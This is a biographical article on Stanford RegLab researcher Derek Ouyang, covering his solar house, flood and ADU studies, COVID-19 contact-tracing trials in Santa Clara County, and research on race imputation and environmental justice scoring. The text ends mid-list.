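# Derek Ouyang: from urban design and data to Stanford RegLab

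## Engineering, design and city data before RegLab

Derek Ouyang is a Stanford University researcher who builds data tools for local governments. He trained in engineering and architectural design, taught urban systems at Stanford and co-founded a housing nonprofit before joining the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) as research manager; by July 2026 he was its research director. Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford law professor, directs the lab as a whole. RegLab works with government agencies on data and AI and, in the phrase of Stanford Law School's *Derek Ouyang*, a staff page, "builds the evidence base and technology for effective governance". Several of Ouyang's projects there belong to the study of algorithmic fairness: whether automated or data-driven decisions treat groups of people justly, and how anyone would measure that. The question has more bite when a government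 decides. A shopper can leave a bad store, but a household that a county's formula passes over for aid cannot easily apply to another county. (David Ouyang, a cardiologist who also works on AI, is a different person.)

### A solar house

Ouyang earned two Stanford bachelor's degrees in 2013, in civil engineering and architectural design, and a master's in structural engineering in 2015, according to Development Asia's *Derek Ouyang*. During those years he managed Stanford's first entry in the Solar Decathlon, a U.S. Department of Energy competition in which university teams design and build a solar-powered house. In late 2011, Ouyang and five other students looked for faculty advisers and university support for the project. The Stanford Daily's *Solar Decathlon offers student designers’ dream job* (2013) reported that over 200 people had worked on it by the end, 20 to 50 at a time.

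A decathlon house competed in ten contests worth 100 points each. They ranged from architecture and engineering to hot water, appliances and home entertainment, for which the students had to host a movie night, according to Stanford Magazine's *Building a Better Abode* (2013). A jury of industry professionals judged some contests and the organizers measured others. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Balance Contest* gave full marks to any house that produced at least as much electricity as it used during contest week. The department's *Affordability Contest* gave 100 points to any house that a professional estimator priced at $250,000 or less, and none to a house priced at $600,000 or more.

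Stanford's house, Start.Home, came fifth of 19 with 933.125 points, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Build Challenge* results. All 19 teams got full marks for energy balance, so it did not affect the ranking. Stanford finished just under 19 points behind the winner, the Vienna University of Technology, and most of that gap came from architecture, where the jury gave Stanford 75 and Vienna 91. Stanford tied for first in affordability, but every house under the cost ceiling got full marks. Start.Home cost $234,092 and Norwich University's house $168,385, according to the American Solar Energy Society's *SOLAR DECATHLON 2013 Energizes Southern California Audiences*, and both earned 100. Ouyang thought the team had done well for a short-staffed first-time entrant. "I think fifth place is pretty damn good," he said in a news release reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Stanford Students’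 “Start.Home” Debuted At Solar Decathlon* (2013).

Two ideas from the house lasted beyond the contest. One was the "core", a 12-by-15-foot box containing the kitchen, bathroom, plumbing, wiring and mechanical systems. A factory could make identical cores while the rooms around them varied, roughly as carmakers do with an engine and a chassis. The other was to make residents aware of their energy use. Ouyang learned that a ranger and his family would live in the house after the contest, on Stanford's Jasper Ridge preserve, and concluded that the team had been "doing it all wrong", because hidden automation would save energy but leave the family ignorant of how much they used. The students redesigned the core around a display that showed residents their own consumption. "We want to make sustainable people, not just a sustainable home," Ouyang told the Los Angeles Times in *Stanford calls in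 tech firepower for solar Start.Home* (2013).

### Teaching, and a flood study that grew out of a class

According to Stanford University, Ouyang then taught there for seven years. He lectured in the Sustainable Urban Systems Initiative, in which, according to Campus Compact's *Derek Ouyang*, graduate students work with local governments and community groups on city problems. He also helped develop the Stanford Future Bay Initiative, a program on local climate impacts founded by the geophysicist Jenny Suckale. Jack Lundquist, who did project work for the initiative, lists projects on reviving South Stockton and on the urban future of San Jose.

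In 2017–18 Suckale and Ouyang taught a year-long course called Shaping the Future of the Bay Area. Several people they consulted assumed that floods would affect only those who lived in the flooded areas, which surprised Suckale, according to Stanford News (*Stanford researchers project regionwide commute disruption with Bay Area coastal flooding*, 2020). The resulting study, *When floods hit the road* (2020), tested that assumption on morning car commutes. Indraneel Kasmalkar and Katherine Serafin led the research, and Ouyang is sixth of the paper's seven authors.

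To model where people live and work, the team used a federal dataset that gives the number of employees who live in one census block and work in another. Blocks are the smallest census areas. They make up block groups, which in turn make up tracts, and population statistics for small areas usually describe block groups or tracts. The model sends commuters onto the region's road network in four batches, of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Each batch takes the fastest routes given the congestion from earlier batches. The team then laid flood maps over the roads for water levels of 12, 24 and 36 inches, closed any segment under more than three inches of water, and simulated the morning commute again.

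Overlaying the flood map on the planners' road network produced errors. The network represents curved highways as straight lines, some of which cross water that the real road goes around. It also has no elevations, so the overlay treats bridges well above the bay as flooded and wrongly closes roads that cross small creeks. At 36 inches, the uncorrected overlay made 16 percent of commutes impossible. After the team fixed all three errors, the figure fell to 5 percent, which means about two thirds of the apparent damage had come from the data.

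After the corrections, 12 inches of water made 1 percent of commutes impossible and delayed another 5 percent by more than half an hour. These shares were almost the same at 24 inches but rose to 5 and 12 percent at 36 inches. People who could not get to work mostly lived or worked in the flooded areas, but the delays affected people elsewhere. In Santa Rosa, more than 20 miles from the bay's shore, between 20 and 50 percent of residents faced delays of 30 minutes or more at the lowest water level, while in Silicon Valley fewer than 5 percent did, even at the highest level.

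Kasmalkar and colleagues explain the difference by "metric reach", the number of distinct miles of road a driver can cover within five miles of a starting point. Where reach is high, drivers have other routes when a highway closes. In a regression across the nine Bay Area counties, reach predicted average delay (p = 0.003) and the share of road capacity under water did not (p = 0.259). But nine counties are very few for a regression with two predictors, and Marin County has the lowest reach, the most flooding and the longest delays, so the result is stronger evidence that roads matter than that flooding doesn't. San Mateo County is more convincing evidence for their explanation. It has the second-largest share of flooded road capacity, yet its drivers lose about 0.02 minutes per mile, compared with 1.2 in Marin. However, 13 percent of San Mateo's commutes become impossible.

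Who a flood hurts depends on which harm the analyst counts, and a follow-up study added a third, traffic accidents. *Coastal Flooding Increases Traffic Delays and Accidents*, a 2021 policy brief from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment co-written by Ouyang and three others, reported that accidents across the region rise most at low water levels, when highway traffic spills into residential streets, whereas delays rise sharply only at high water levels. A planner who considered only delays would favor fast travel over safe streets, and the brief warns that lower-income neighborhoods beside highways may suffer as a result.

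### City Systems and the lots of East Palo Alto

In 2017 Ouyang and Rob Best, who had led construction of Start.Home, founded City Systems, a nonprofit consultancy that does data projects with governments and community groups in Northern California. It has stayed tiny, and did not hire its first employee until April 2021. Much of its work concerns accessory dwelling units (ADUs), small second homes on residential lots, such as backyard cottages or converted garages. The City of East Palo Alto's *Accessory Dwelling Unit (ADU) and Junior ADU* (2020) defines an ADU as having a full kitchen and at least a partial bathroom.

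East Palo Alto, a lower-income city in Silicon Valley, already had many such homes, but few were legal. The city had approved only 36 between 2014 and its *Accessory Dwelling Unit Task Force Presentation*. Ouyang told The Campanile, a student newspaper in neighboring Palo Alto, that "a lot of housing in our communities" is "basically informal". An inspector who cites an unpermitted garage apartment for safety violations may also leave its tenants homeless. The EPA Second Unit Task Force (2019), a body of residents, officials and nonprofits, spent two years on that dilemma. City Systems belonged to its working group, which set out to convert four garages as pilots. City Systems also designed the framework of ten strategies in the task force's final report.

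Before anyone could argue about better rules, someone had to find out what the existing lots could hold. Ouyang, Chaudhuri and Waggoner (2017), in *Detached ADUs in East Palo Alto*, did this one parcel at a time:

1. They matched the county's parcel map to property records and found 3,936 lots with single-family zoning.
2. For each lot, a program read a Google Maps image and picked out the streets, the house and the land that the house left open.
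3. It found the largest rectangle that would fit in the open land, then shrank it to allow for setbacks, the strips that builders must leave empty along property lines and around the house.
4. If the remaining rectangle could hold a unit of 8 by 20 feet, the lot passed.

By this test 3,065 lots, or 78 percent, had room for a detached ADU. This count was generous, because the program ignored trees, pools, sheds and driveways, and roughly half of its rectangles lay in front or side yards, where, according to the report, owners may not want an ADU. The test also apparently left out the city's minimum lot size for a detached ADU, which was 7,500 square feet. The EPA Second Unit Task Force found that the lot-size rules limited detached ADUs to 13 percent of single-family parcels and attached ones to 50 percent, so most lots with room for a detached ADU could not legally have one.

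This method extends easily to comparing versions of an ordinance. The analyst turns each rule into a test on data already on file for every lot, runs all the lots through both versions, and maps those whose results change. For example, a hypothetical backyard might be 50 feet wide and 20 feet deep. The 2017 rules required six feet of clearance at the rear, six from the house and three on each side, which would leave a strip of 8 by 44 feet, enough for the smallest unit, at 160 square feet. With rear and side setbacks of four feet, the figure in later state law, the strip would be 10 by 42 feet and could fit a 9-by-36-foot unit, with twice the floor area. A small change in an ordinance can therefore decide whether a family gets a storage room or a home, and a council can learn how many families are affected only by counting actual lots.

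In 2020 City Systems did such an analysis for East Palo Alto, testing how scenarios for a new ADU ordinance would change which parcels were eligible. The city held a community meeting on the update on August 18, according to the task force's list of *Presentations and Workshops*, and adopted the ordinance on November 17. City Systems claims only that its technical report, along with a public workshop and a survey, "ultimately informed" the result. State legislation had already removed the largest barrier, minimum lot sizes, from 2020, so the city had only finer details to settle, such as open space, height and design.

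In April 2023 the California Department of Housing and Community Development's *Review of East Palo Alto's Accessory Dwelling Unit (ADU) Ordinance* (2023) found that the ordinance conflicted with state law on about ten points. Its open-space rule could block an 800-square-foot unit that the state guarantees, and its requirement that an ADU look "compatible" with the main house relied too much on an official's judgment. Other findings, including the one on height limits, were based on state law that took effect only in 2023, so no one could have followed it in 2020. In February 2024 the City of East Palo Alto (2024) approved new rules to comply with state law.

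### From eligibility to an actual garage

For a housing center in Napa and Sonoma counties, City Systems built a web tool in 2020 that applies the same tests to a single address, so a homeowner can check whether an ADU is allowed there. When a town changes its zoning, staff update the tool by editing a spreadsheet. By 2023, versions covered jurisdictions in nine more California counties, including Los Angeles, Orange and Alameda. A related tool from 2022 lets members of a housing group, the Casita Coalition, search ADU statutes alongside the state's interpretations of them.

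Eligibility did not cover the cost of a contractor, however. In May 2021 City Systems received part of a $1.5 million Facebook housing fund to develop Aduo, an open-source kit for turning a garage into a home. After the Decathlon, Ouyang had predicted that the core "might have a comeback", and Aduo recognizably revives it. The 2017 report had proposed a prefabricated core for backyard units and suggested using the same part in garages. In Aduo, the core is an L-shaped kitchen and bathroom module that workers assemble off-site, mostly from Home Depot and Ikea parts. They clear and insulate the garage, bring in water and power, then roll the module in.

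The first demonstration, in North Fair Oaks, was complete by February 2023. Ouyang told the Mountain View Voice (*Meet the Stanford grad who created a plug-in ADU*, 2023) that it cost $150,000, against a goal of $100,000. A local housing nonprofit had quoted $300,000 to $400,000 for a prefabricated cottage delivered by crane. Permits took close to half a year and construction about three months, and the family lost its driveway. The gap between goal and cost matters to the owners Aduo is for. Ouyang pointed to a state program that lends qualifying households up to $80,000 for an ADU. A household that borrowed the full $80,000 would need another $20,000 at the target price, but $70,000 at the actual price. A second project, in East Palo Alto, was under way that November.

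The San Francisco Chronicle's *Fixing Our City* podcast featured Ouyang and Aduo in a February 2023 episode titled "What do you get when you cross academia with government?" By then Ouyang was running City Systems while employed at RegLab, where he had led its pandemic work with Santa Clara County.

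## Pandemic response with Santa Clara County, 2020 to 2022

Ouyang came to the county work through his teaching. In spring 2020 he was still a lecturer in the Future Bay Initiative, and he spent that quarter on "COVID-19 rapid response" with local governments and community groups, according to MapScaping's *COVID-19 Spatial Research*. The initiative's May 20 slides, *Leveraging data to support local government and nonprofit partners in COVID-19 response* (2020), list 19 students and eight mentors, including Ouyang. The initiative and RegLab began a partnership with the county in July, after working with the City of San Jose, according to Stanford Law School's *Public Health Innovation Through a County-Stanford Partnership*.

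Stanford University says Ouyang "spearheaded" RegLab's COVID-19 work with the county health department, while Stanford News' *How Stanford Scholars Collaborated with County Health Officials and a Local Community* (2021) says he "helped lead" the lab's response. The second wording is safer, since Ho directed the lab and county officials came up with some of the projects. Sarah Rudman, the physician who ran the county's contact tracing, and Alexis D'Agostino, a senior research specialist there, co-wrote most of the resulting papers.

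### Whom the phone data missed

One early product was a dashboard that tracked residents' movements using cell phone data. Much of this kind of data came from SafeGraph, which collected locations from about 47 million devices and did not disclose which apps supplied them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the California governor's office used SafeGraph's data.

Ouyang co-wrote *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which tested whom such data missed. The study used polling places because records existed of how many people voted there and of their age and race. The researchers matched 539,607 voters in North Carolina's 2018 general election to 558 voting locations, divided SafeGraph's visits at each location by the number of people who had voted there, and tested whether that ratio varied with the voters' age and race. They found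 that SafeGraph was less likely to capture older and non-white voters, two groups at high risk from COVID-19. The cause might be phone ownership, or poor reception in rural areas where more old people live. A county that sent testing sites wherever phones showed crowds would send too few to these groups.

Phone data could still show that a policy had failed. In *Science Translation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Maldonado, Peng and colleagues, again including Ouyang, found that visits did not materially fall when the Bay Area limited shops to 20 percent of capacity.

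### Matching patients to tracers who speak Spanish

A contact tracer phones a person who has tested positive, asks who else may have caught the virus and explains how to isolate. Personal questions from a government caller may frighten someone worried about a job or immigration status. In Santa Clara County, Latino residents were about a quarter of the population and more than half of the cases. *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing* (Lu, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 60 tracers spoke Spanish in August 2020, in an operation that grew to over 900. Lisa Lu, a RegLab research fellow, was the lead author, and Ouyang was sixth of seven.

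The county also did not use those 60 well, because it assigned cases without regard to language. A tracer who reached a Spanish speaker had to dial an interpreter into the call, often after a long hold, and some calls dropped. The county could not simply look up who needed Spanish, because lab reports often gave only a name, a birth date and an address.

RegLab's team built a model to guess a patient's language from those three items. It used four predictors: the patient's age and separate scores for address, last name and first name. The address score came from census data on Spanish speakers in the patient's census block group. The last-name score also came from census data, and the first-name score came from a list of names on mortgage applications. The team divided each predictor into ranges and used them to group county voter records from L2, a commercial vendor, which include each voter's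 likely language. The risk score for each combination of ranges was the share of voters in it listed as Spanish speakers. A patient with common Latino first and last names in a heavily Spanish-speaking neighborhood would score high.

The team also tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but county leaders wanted a method they could understand. They had already tried sending cases from certain ZIP codes to teams with more language skills, and the new model was a finer version of the same idea.

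New cases usually arrived in three batches a day. Software located each address, calculated the score and flagged patients above a cutoff of 0.82, which the team chose to match the number of cases bilingual staff could take. It sent flagged cases to a seven-member "language specialty team", mostly fluent Spanish speakers, before anyone made the first call.

In voter records that the team had kept out of training, 88 percent of the people the model flagged were listed as Spanish speakers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an algorithm produced some of L2's language labels and the records omit noncitizens, who cannot register to vote. The model had flagged everyone in the trial's control group, but tracers used an interpreter in only 23 percent of those cases. Some of the others never completed an interview, and about 12 percent would have reached a Spanish-speaking tracer by chance,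 but many flagged patients probably managed in English.

### What the trial found

The seven people on the specialty team could not handle every flagged case, so the researchers could run a randomized trial without leaving bilingual staff idle. Whenever a batch held more flagged cases than the specialty team could take, the researchers randomly chose which ones it got, and the rest went through the usual process. Between December 3, 2020 and February 6, 2021, the trial covered 3,258 cases in 64 batches, with 1,599 assigned to the specialty team and 1,659 to the control group.

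When the winter surge hit, the county began handing out cases immediately, and the specialty team handled only 311 of its 1,599 cases. Lu and colleagues therefore gave two estimates. The first compares patients by the group they were assigned to, which dilutes the effect because most patients in the treatment group never reached the team. The second is the effect on patients who reached the team only because of the lottery, calculated roughly by dividing the first estimate by the extra share of patients the team handled in the treatment group.

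| Outcome | Control group | Effect as assigned (standard error) | Effect on patients who reached the team because of the lottery (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until interview completed | 1.25 | −0.14 (0.06) | −0.57 (0.27) |
| Interview completed the same day | 14% | +5 points (1) | +12 points (6) |
| Refused interview | 2% | −1 point (under 1) | −4 points (2) |
| Interpreter used | 23% | −3 points (2) | −11 points (7) |
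| Interview completed at all | 74% | 0 points (2) | +1 point (8) |
| Named at least one contact | 8% | 0 points (1) | 0 points (4) |

The best-supported result is the time saved, 0.57 days or just under 14 hours, though the standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about one hour to 26. The estimate for refusals is less certain. Only 2 percent of the control group refused, so a drop of four points is possible only if the patients it applies to were unusually likely to refuse, and the true effect is probably smaller. Matching did not get more patients to complete an interview or name a contact. Faster calls could slow the virus because patients learn sooner how to isolate, but the trial did not measure infections. Publicity has sometimes overstated the results. Stanford Impact Labs' *What Becomes Possible When Machine Learning and Community Outreach Work in Tandem?* described the 12-point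 gain as completed outreach to all of a patient's contacts, but the trial measured only the patient's own interview.

The comparison may also overstate the specialty team's effect, because some of its members came from the general pool, where they would have reached some Spanish speakers anyway. Of the 411 tracers who answered a survey, 45 percent said interpreters added considerable time or a great deal of time. Rudman said in Stanford HAI's *Closing Language Gaps To Improve COVID-19 Tracing* (2021) that tracers had sounded frustrated before the change, and afterward talked about families who stayed on the phone only because the caller spoke Spanish.

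### Is it fair to guess?

Guessing a patient's language from a name and a neighborhood is close to guessing ethnicity. A government could use the same scores to give Latino residents worse service or single them out for enforcement. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the worry that machine learning can encode bias, but answer that the county used the scores to give people better service. Its old practice of ignoring language was not neutral, since it left Spanish speakers on hold while bilingual tracers phoned other people.

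The limited harm from mistakes is another argument for the system. If the model wrongly flags an English speaker, that person gets a tracer who probably speaks English too. A Spanish speaker the model misses still gets an interpreter, but is slightly less likely to reach a bilingual tracer by chance, since some of those tracers are now on the specialty team. The model tends to miss Spanish speakers with less typical names or fewer Spanish-speaking neighbors. It also did nothing for speakers of other languages, in a county where over half of households speak something other than English at home, according to *A language-matching model to improve equity and efficiency of COVID-19 contact tracing*, the Santa Clara County Public Health Department's summary of the project.

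Lu and colleagues regard the model as a stopgap until testing sites can record each patient's language and pass it on promptly. That seems right, because asking people is more accurate than guessing and works just as well for someone with an unusual surname.

### Which doors to knock on

Testing left similar gaps. Latino residents make up about 60 percent of East San Jose's population, but they were only 49 percent of visitors to a nearby church testing site and 31 percent of those at the county fairgrounds. Analilia Garcia, who managed racial and health equity for the department, told Stanford News that people lacked childcare, transport or time off work. The county recruited community health workers, or *promotores*, from a local women's cooperative to offer tests at people's homes, and RegLab helped decide which homes they visited.

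*Evaluation of Allocation Schemes of COVID-19 Testing Resources* (Chugg, Lu and colleagues, 2021), with Ouyang as third author, compared three methods of allocating tests between December 2020 and February 2021. The team divided the area into walkable segments of about 100 households. One method sent workers to the segments with the most new cases per person. Another let the promotores choose, since they might know, for example, about a recent party. The third, uncertainty sampling, chose the areas where the share of positive tests could plausibly be highest.

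Uncertainty sampling ranks neighborhoods by the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for their rate of positive tests. Suppose one neighborhood has 10 positives in 100 tests and another has none in 10. By the standard exact formula, the upper limit is 18 percent for the first and 31 percent for the second, because ten tests provide so little information. Workers therefore go to the second neighborhood, where an outbreak could be going unnoticed because hardly anyone gets tested.

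Under uncertainty sampling, 10.8 percent of tests were positive (95 percent interval 6.8 to 16.0), compared with 6.4 percent under local knowledge (4.1 to 9.4) and 2.6 percent in areas with many known cases (0.7 to 6.6). But people were far more willing to take a test where the promotores had chosen to go, and half of those visits produced one, compared with 23 percent under uncertainty sampling and 11 percent in the areas with known cases. If each successful visit meant one test, 100 visits would find about 3.2 infections with local knowledge and 2.5 with uncertainty sampling. A county with well-connected health workers might therefore do as well by asking them where to go. Chugg and colleagues point out that uncertainty sampling is most useful where no such network exists.

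The program increased testing. For both data-driven methods, the researchers randomly left half of the top-ranked segments unvisited, and residents of the visited segments got 60 to 90 percent more tests than residents of the others. Nearly 88 percent of the people tested at home were Latino. Only 9 percent were Asian, compared with 33 percent at the church and 38 percent at the fairgrounds, so the program addressed only the gap for Latino residents. It was also small, with 756 usable tests compared with almost 165,000 at the fairgrounds. Even so, Rudman told Stanford Impact Labs that it had the greatest impact of the RegLab projects.

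### More help, then less

In early 2021 the county started "high-touch" tracing for vulnerable neighborhoods. Bilingual tracers stayed in contact with patients for up to 20 days and helped them get food, cash, rent or a motel room. Some could not isolate without this help. Lu, Ouyang and colleagues evaluated the program in *Integrating social services with disease investigation* by randomly assigning ZIP codes each week, covering 5,430 cases from February to May. Ouyang worked on the study's design, data and analysis. Among patients who got high-touch tracing because of the random assignment, referrals to services rose by 8.4 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.8 to 15.9). The share who received any service rose by 4.9 points, but the interval includes zero (−0.2 to 10.0). The evidence is firmer for food assistance, with the share receiving it also up 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1).

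By the end of the year the county was replacing phone calls with an online survey. Raymond, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated vs. manual case investigation and contact tracing for pandemic surveillance*, randomized when ZIP codes switched, while the most vulnerable areas kept calls the longest. The study covered 106,522 cases in 29 ZIP codes. Automation cut the share of eleven key facts the county learned about each patient, such as symptoms and employer, by 29 percentage points (standard error 8). A call cost about $7.91 in wages and a survey at most five cents.

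Raymond and colleagues also checked whether the survey lost more information about some racial groups than others. They estimated patients' race from names and addresses, a method Ouyang later used on health records, and found no evidence of a difference. The result for Hispanic patients, a loss of 30 points with a standard error of 6, is fairly reassuring, but the loss for Black patients was 32 points with a standard error of 51, so the study could have missed a very large gap. The team originally wanted to learn whether phone calls slowed the virus, but because of the Omicron surge, 87 percent of cases in the phone group did not get a call. None of the county studies established an effect on infections.

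In *Leveraging genomic sequencing data to evaluate disease surveillance strategies*, Anderson, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) also tested whether pairs of patients whom the county had linked carried viruses with genomes similar enough for one to have plausibly infected the other. Infection was plausible for 83 percent of the pairs linked by contact tracing, but most of those pairs shared a home address, which the lab reports already showed. The figure was 68 percent for pairs linked by school reports and only 15 percent for those linked by workplace reports, perhaps because schools often had nurses do the reporting, while employers often left it to offsite human resources staff.

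### Working inside the health department

Rudman told Stanford Impact Labs that many academics and companies had offered to help, but that the county could not wait for typical long-term studies. RegLab instead worked within the county's own operations. Ouyang called it "a bureaucratic and technical challenge" to link addresses from the IT department, building sizes from the tax assessor and population data from the Registrar of Voters. For language matching, the team first had to speed up the county's software for processing new cases, and then asked tracers whether the people flagged as Spanish speakers really spoke Spanish.

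This arrangement gave researchers data and access that outsiders rarely get, but it also put the county's needs first. When cases surged, staff abandoned the random assignments, and the trials lost much of their statistical power. Stanford and the county classified the door-to-door, high-touch and survey studies as public health surveillance, which exempted them from ethics board review. The county did its own privacy and compliance review of the high-touch and survey studies.

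After the language trial, the county extended language matching to all of its contact tracing. Lu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the county kept high-touch tracing for months after ending the rest of the program, and continued some of the social support after that. Ouyang told Stanford Impact Labs that RegLab wants its solutions to last in government "without our being involved in the long run". The county still has the language-matching tools in case it needs to trace contacts again.

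## Measuring fairness in health records and public funding, 2023 to 2024

An agency that does not record race cannot check directly whether it treats racial groups differently. RegLab had this problem in Santa Clara County, where it had to estimate patients' race from names and addresses. Many federal agencies hold no race data, partly because of the Privacy Act of 1974, and many lenders don't collect it or aren't allowed to. The usual workaround is race imputation, which means estimating the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. But if an analyst can recover race from other data, a supposedly race-blind algorithm might do the same. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, and they worry that with enough data, deleting the race column does not make an algorithm any more race-blind.

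*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (2023) tested both the workaround and the concern on medical records. Lingwei Cheng of Carnegie Mellon University and Isabel Gallegos of Stanford co-led the study. Ouyang was the third author, followed by Jacob Goldin, of the University of Chicago's law school, and Ho.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Their starting point was a standard formula, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG):

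$$P(R \mid S,F,G) = \frac{P(R \mid S)\;P(F \mid R)\;P(G \mid R)}{\sum_{r} P(r \mid S)\;P(F \mid r)\;P(G \mid r)}$$

R is a racial group, S a surname, F a first name and G a census block group. The first term in the numerator is the share of people with that surname who belong to the racial group, from census tables. The second is the share of the racial group's members who have that first name, from mortgage applications. The third is the share of the racial group's national population that lives in that block group. The denominator adds up the same product for every racial group, so that the probabilities sum to one.

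Cheng and colleagues list the inputs for a Michael Smith who lives in a particular Nebraska block group. The last column here follows from the formula.

| Group | Share of Smiths in the group | Share of the group named Michael | Share of the group living in the block group | Probability for this Michael Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.709 | 0.027 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 86.9% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.009 | 0.015 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.7% |
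| Other | 0.022 | 0.020 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0% |
| Black | 0.231 | 0.015 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% |
| Hispanic | 0.024 | 0.006 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.005 | 0.009 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | under 0.1% |

Based on his surname alone, he would have a 23 percent chance of being Black and a less than 1 percent chance of being American Indian or Alaska Native. Adding his address reverses that order, because his block group contains a share of the country's Native population about 17 times as large as its share of the country's White population.

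Multiplying the three terms is valid only if, within a racial group, names are unrelated to each other and to where people live. This assumption often fails. For example, Americans of Indian and Filipino descent fall into one group but tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

### What machine learning added, and what it didn't

The team used the American Family Cohort, a collection of primary care records with patients from all 50 states. The final sample had 5,178,620 patients who had reported their race, so the researchers could check every prediction. They trained a random forest to predict race on 80 percent of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model started with only the inputs to the BIFSG formula. The team then added age, marital status, insurance, doctor visits, allergies, vital signs, procedures and 1,000 diagnosis codes in stages, until the model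 had 1,232 features.

The researchers scored the models mainly by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. For Black patients, precision is the share of people the model labels Black who are Black, and recall is the share of Black patients the model correctly labels. A stricter cutoff usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores the group's share of the sample, which is 0.09 for Black patients. "Macro" AUPRC is the plain average of the groups' scores, so the score for White patients, who were three quarters of the sample, counts no more than any other group's.

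With the same inputs, machine learning raised macro AUPRC from 0.597 to 0.666. The score for Hispanic patients rose from 0.738 to 0.853, while the score for White patients rose only from 0.953 to 0.964. The forest model seems to have gained by learning curved relationships that simple multiplication misses. However, training it took records from millions of patients whose race was known, so an agency with no race data would have to use a model trained on another organization's records.

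In a second comparison, which started from a lower baseline score, adding all the other features raised macro AUPRC only from 0.585 to 0.621. With all features included, the model identified just 44 percent of Black patients at a cutoff of 50 percent probability. In real records, the clues to race overlap. Someone who knows a patient's name, neighborhood and age learns little more about race from the patient's insurance plan. The textbook argument for redundant encoding, that a thousand weak clues would add up to near certainty, depends on each clue being independent.

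This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but the average does not reflect the results for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Their recall rose by 45 percent when the team added insurance and visit data, by another 23 percent with general health data, and by another 9 percent with diagnoses and procedures. Together, these gains roughly double the share of Native patients the model could find.

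The records also list Spanish as the preferred language of only 0.18 percent of patients, though 12.6 percent of the sample was Hispanic, so one obvious clue to ethnicity was mostly missing. Cheng and colleagues say their results don't rule out redundant encoding elsewhere, and they cite work in which computer vision models predicted patients' race from X-rays with high accuracy. A model can also hurt a group without identifying anyone's race. For example, a lender's model can do so by marking down certain neighborhoods, even with very uncertain information about each applicant.

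### Splitting a category

The formula treats Asians and Pacific Islanders as one group because the name tables do. The random forest could learn from patients' own answers to tell the two groups apart. But with only names and addresses, it identified 72 percent of Asian patients and just 7 percent of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.23 percent of the sample.

Separate estimates for Asian and Pacific Islander patients can be useful even when they are poor. The standard formula put asthma diagnoses at 620 per 10,000 patients in the combined group. The rate for Pacific Islanders was 1,363, nearly twice the Asian rate, though Cheng and colleagues warn that such estimates are noisy. A health department looking only at the combined figure would have no reason to send asthma programs to Pacific Islanders. The combined figure also appears to be lower than the rate for either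 group, so the formula's error went beyond averaging the two together.

### Accurate guesses can still hide a disparity

Good guesses about each person's race can still produce a bad estimate of the gap between groups. Suppose two neighbors named Smith apply for a loan, one Black and one White, and the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being Black. The lender approves only the White applicant. An analyst who weights each application by those probabilities will calculate a 50 percent approval rate for both groups and report no disparity.

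In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024), McCartan, Fisher and colleagues show that this weighting method will often understate disparities, because race usually affects outcomes in ways that names and addresses don't capture. They tested this on voters in North Carolina, who report their race. The most popular method estimated the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration at 24.1 percentage points, when the true gap was 54.6. Their method, which uses the variation among surnames to correct the bias, estimated 48.5. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded traits are accounted for, so it would fail if used to study a lender who discriminates by name.

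Goldin and Ho co-wrote both this critique and the health records study. The critique makes a finding of "no disparity" based on imputed race rather weak evidence, including RegLab's own finding in Santa Clara County that an online survey lost no more information about one racial group than another. A disparity that is detected may well be larger than the estimate.

### Less federal demand for the answer

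Cheng and colleagues had cited Executive Order 13985, which required federal agencies to assess racial equity starting in 2021. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That April, he ordered agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as possible. Under that doctrine, an organization can be liable for a policy that disproportionately harms a racial group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

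Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact part of its rules for recipients of federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to bring disparate impact claims under those rules since 2001, so only agencies could enforce that part. In June 2026 the department issued opinions that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment is unconstitutional and that the main law on fair lending doesn't cover disparate impact. The doctrine survives in employment law, where Congress codified it in 1991, and in housing law, where the Supreme Court confirmed it in 2015. Banks and colleagues worry more about the long run. They think the Court's insistence on colorblindness could endanger even voluntary efforts to choose a model because it produces smaller racial gaps.

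### How California ranks its neighborhoods

California uses CalEnviroScreen to rank census tracts by pollution and vulnerability. All its data are public, and the census reports each tract's racial makeup, so race does not have to be estimated. The dispute is about the formula for the scores. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) calculates them, and its parent agency, CalEPA, has used them to designate roughly the top quarter of tracts as "disadvantaged communities". State law reserves a quarter of the proceeds of California's carbon market for these communities.

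Benjamin Huynh and Elizabeth Chin, then at Stanford, conceived and led an audit of the tool, with Ouyang as fourth of seven authors. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023) rebuilt version 4.0 from its documentation and matched all of the state's designations. Allocative harm occurs when a system wrongly gives or withholds money, services or opportunities. Nature Machine Intelligence published the final paper as *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024).

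OEHHA built the score in four steps:

1. It converted each of 21 measures, such as diesel pollution or unemployment, into a percentile rank among the state's tracts.
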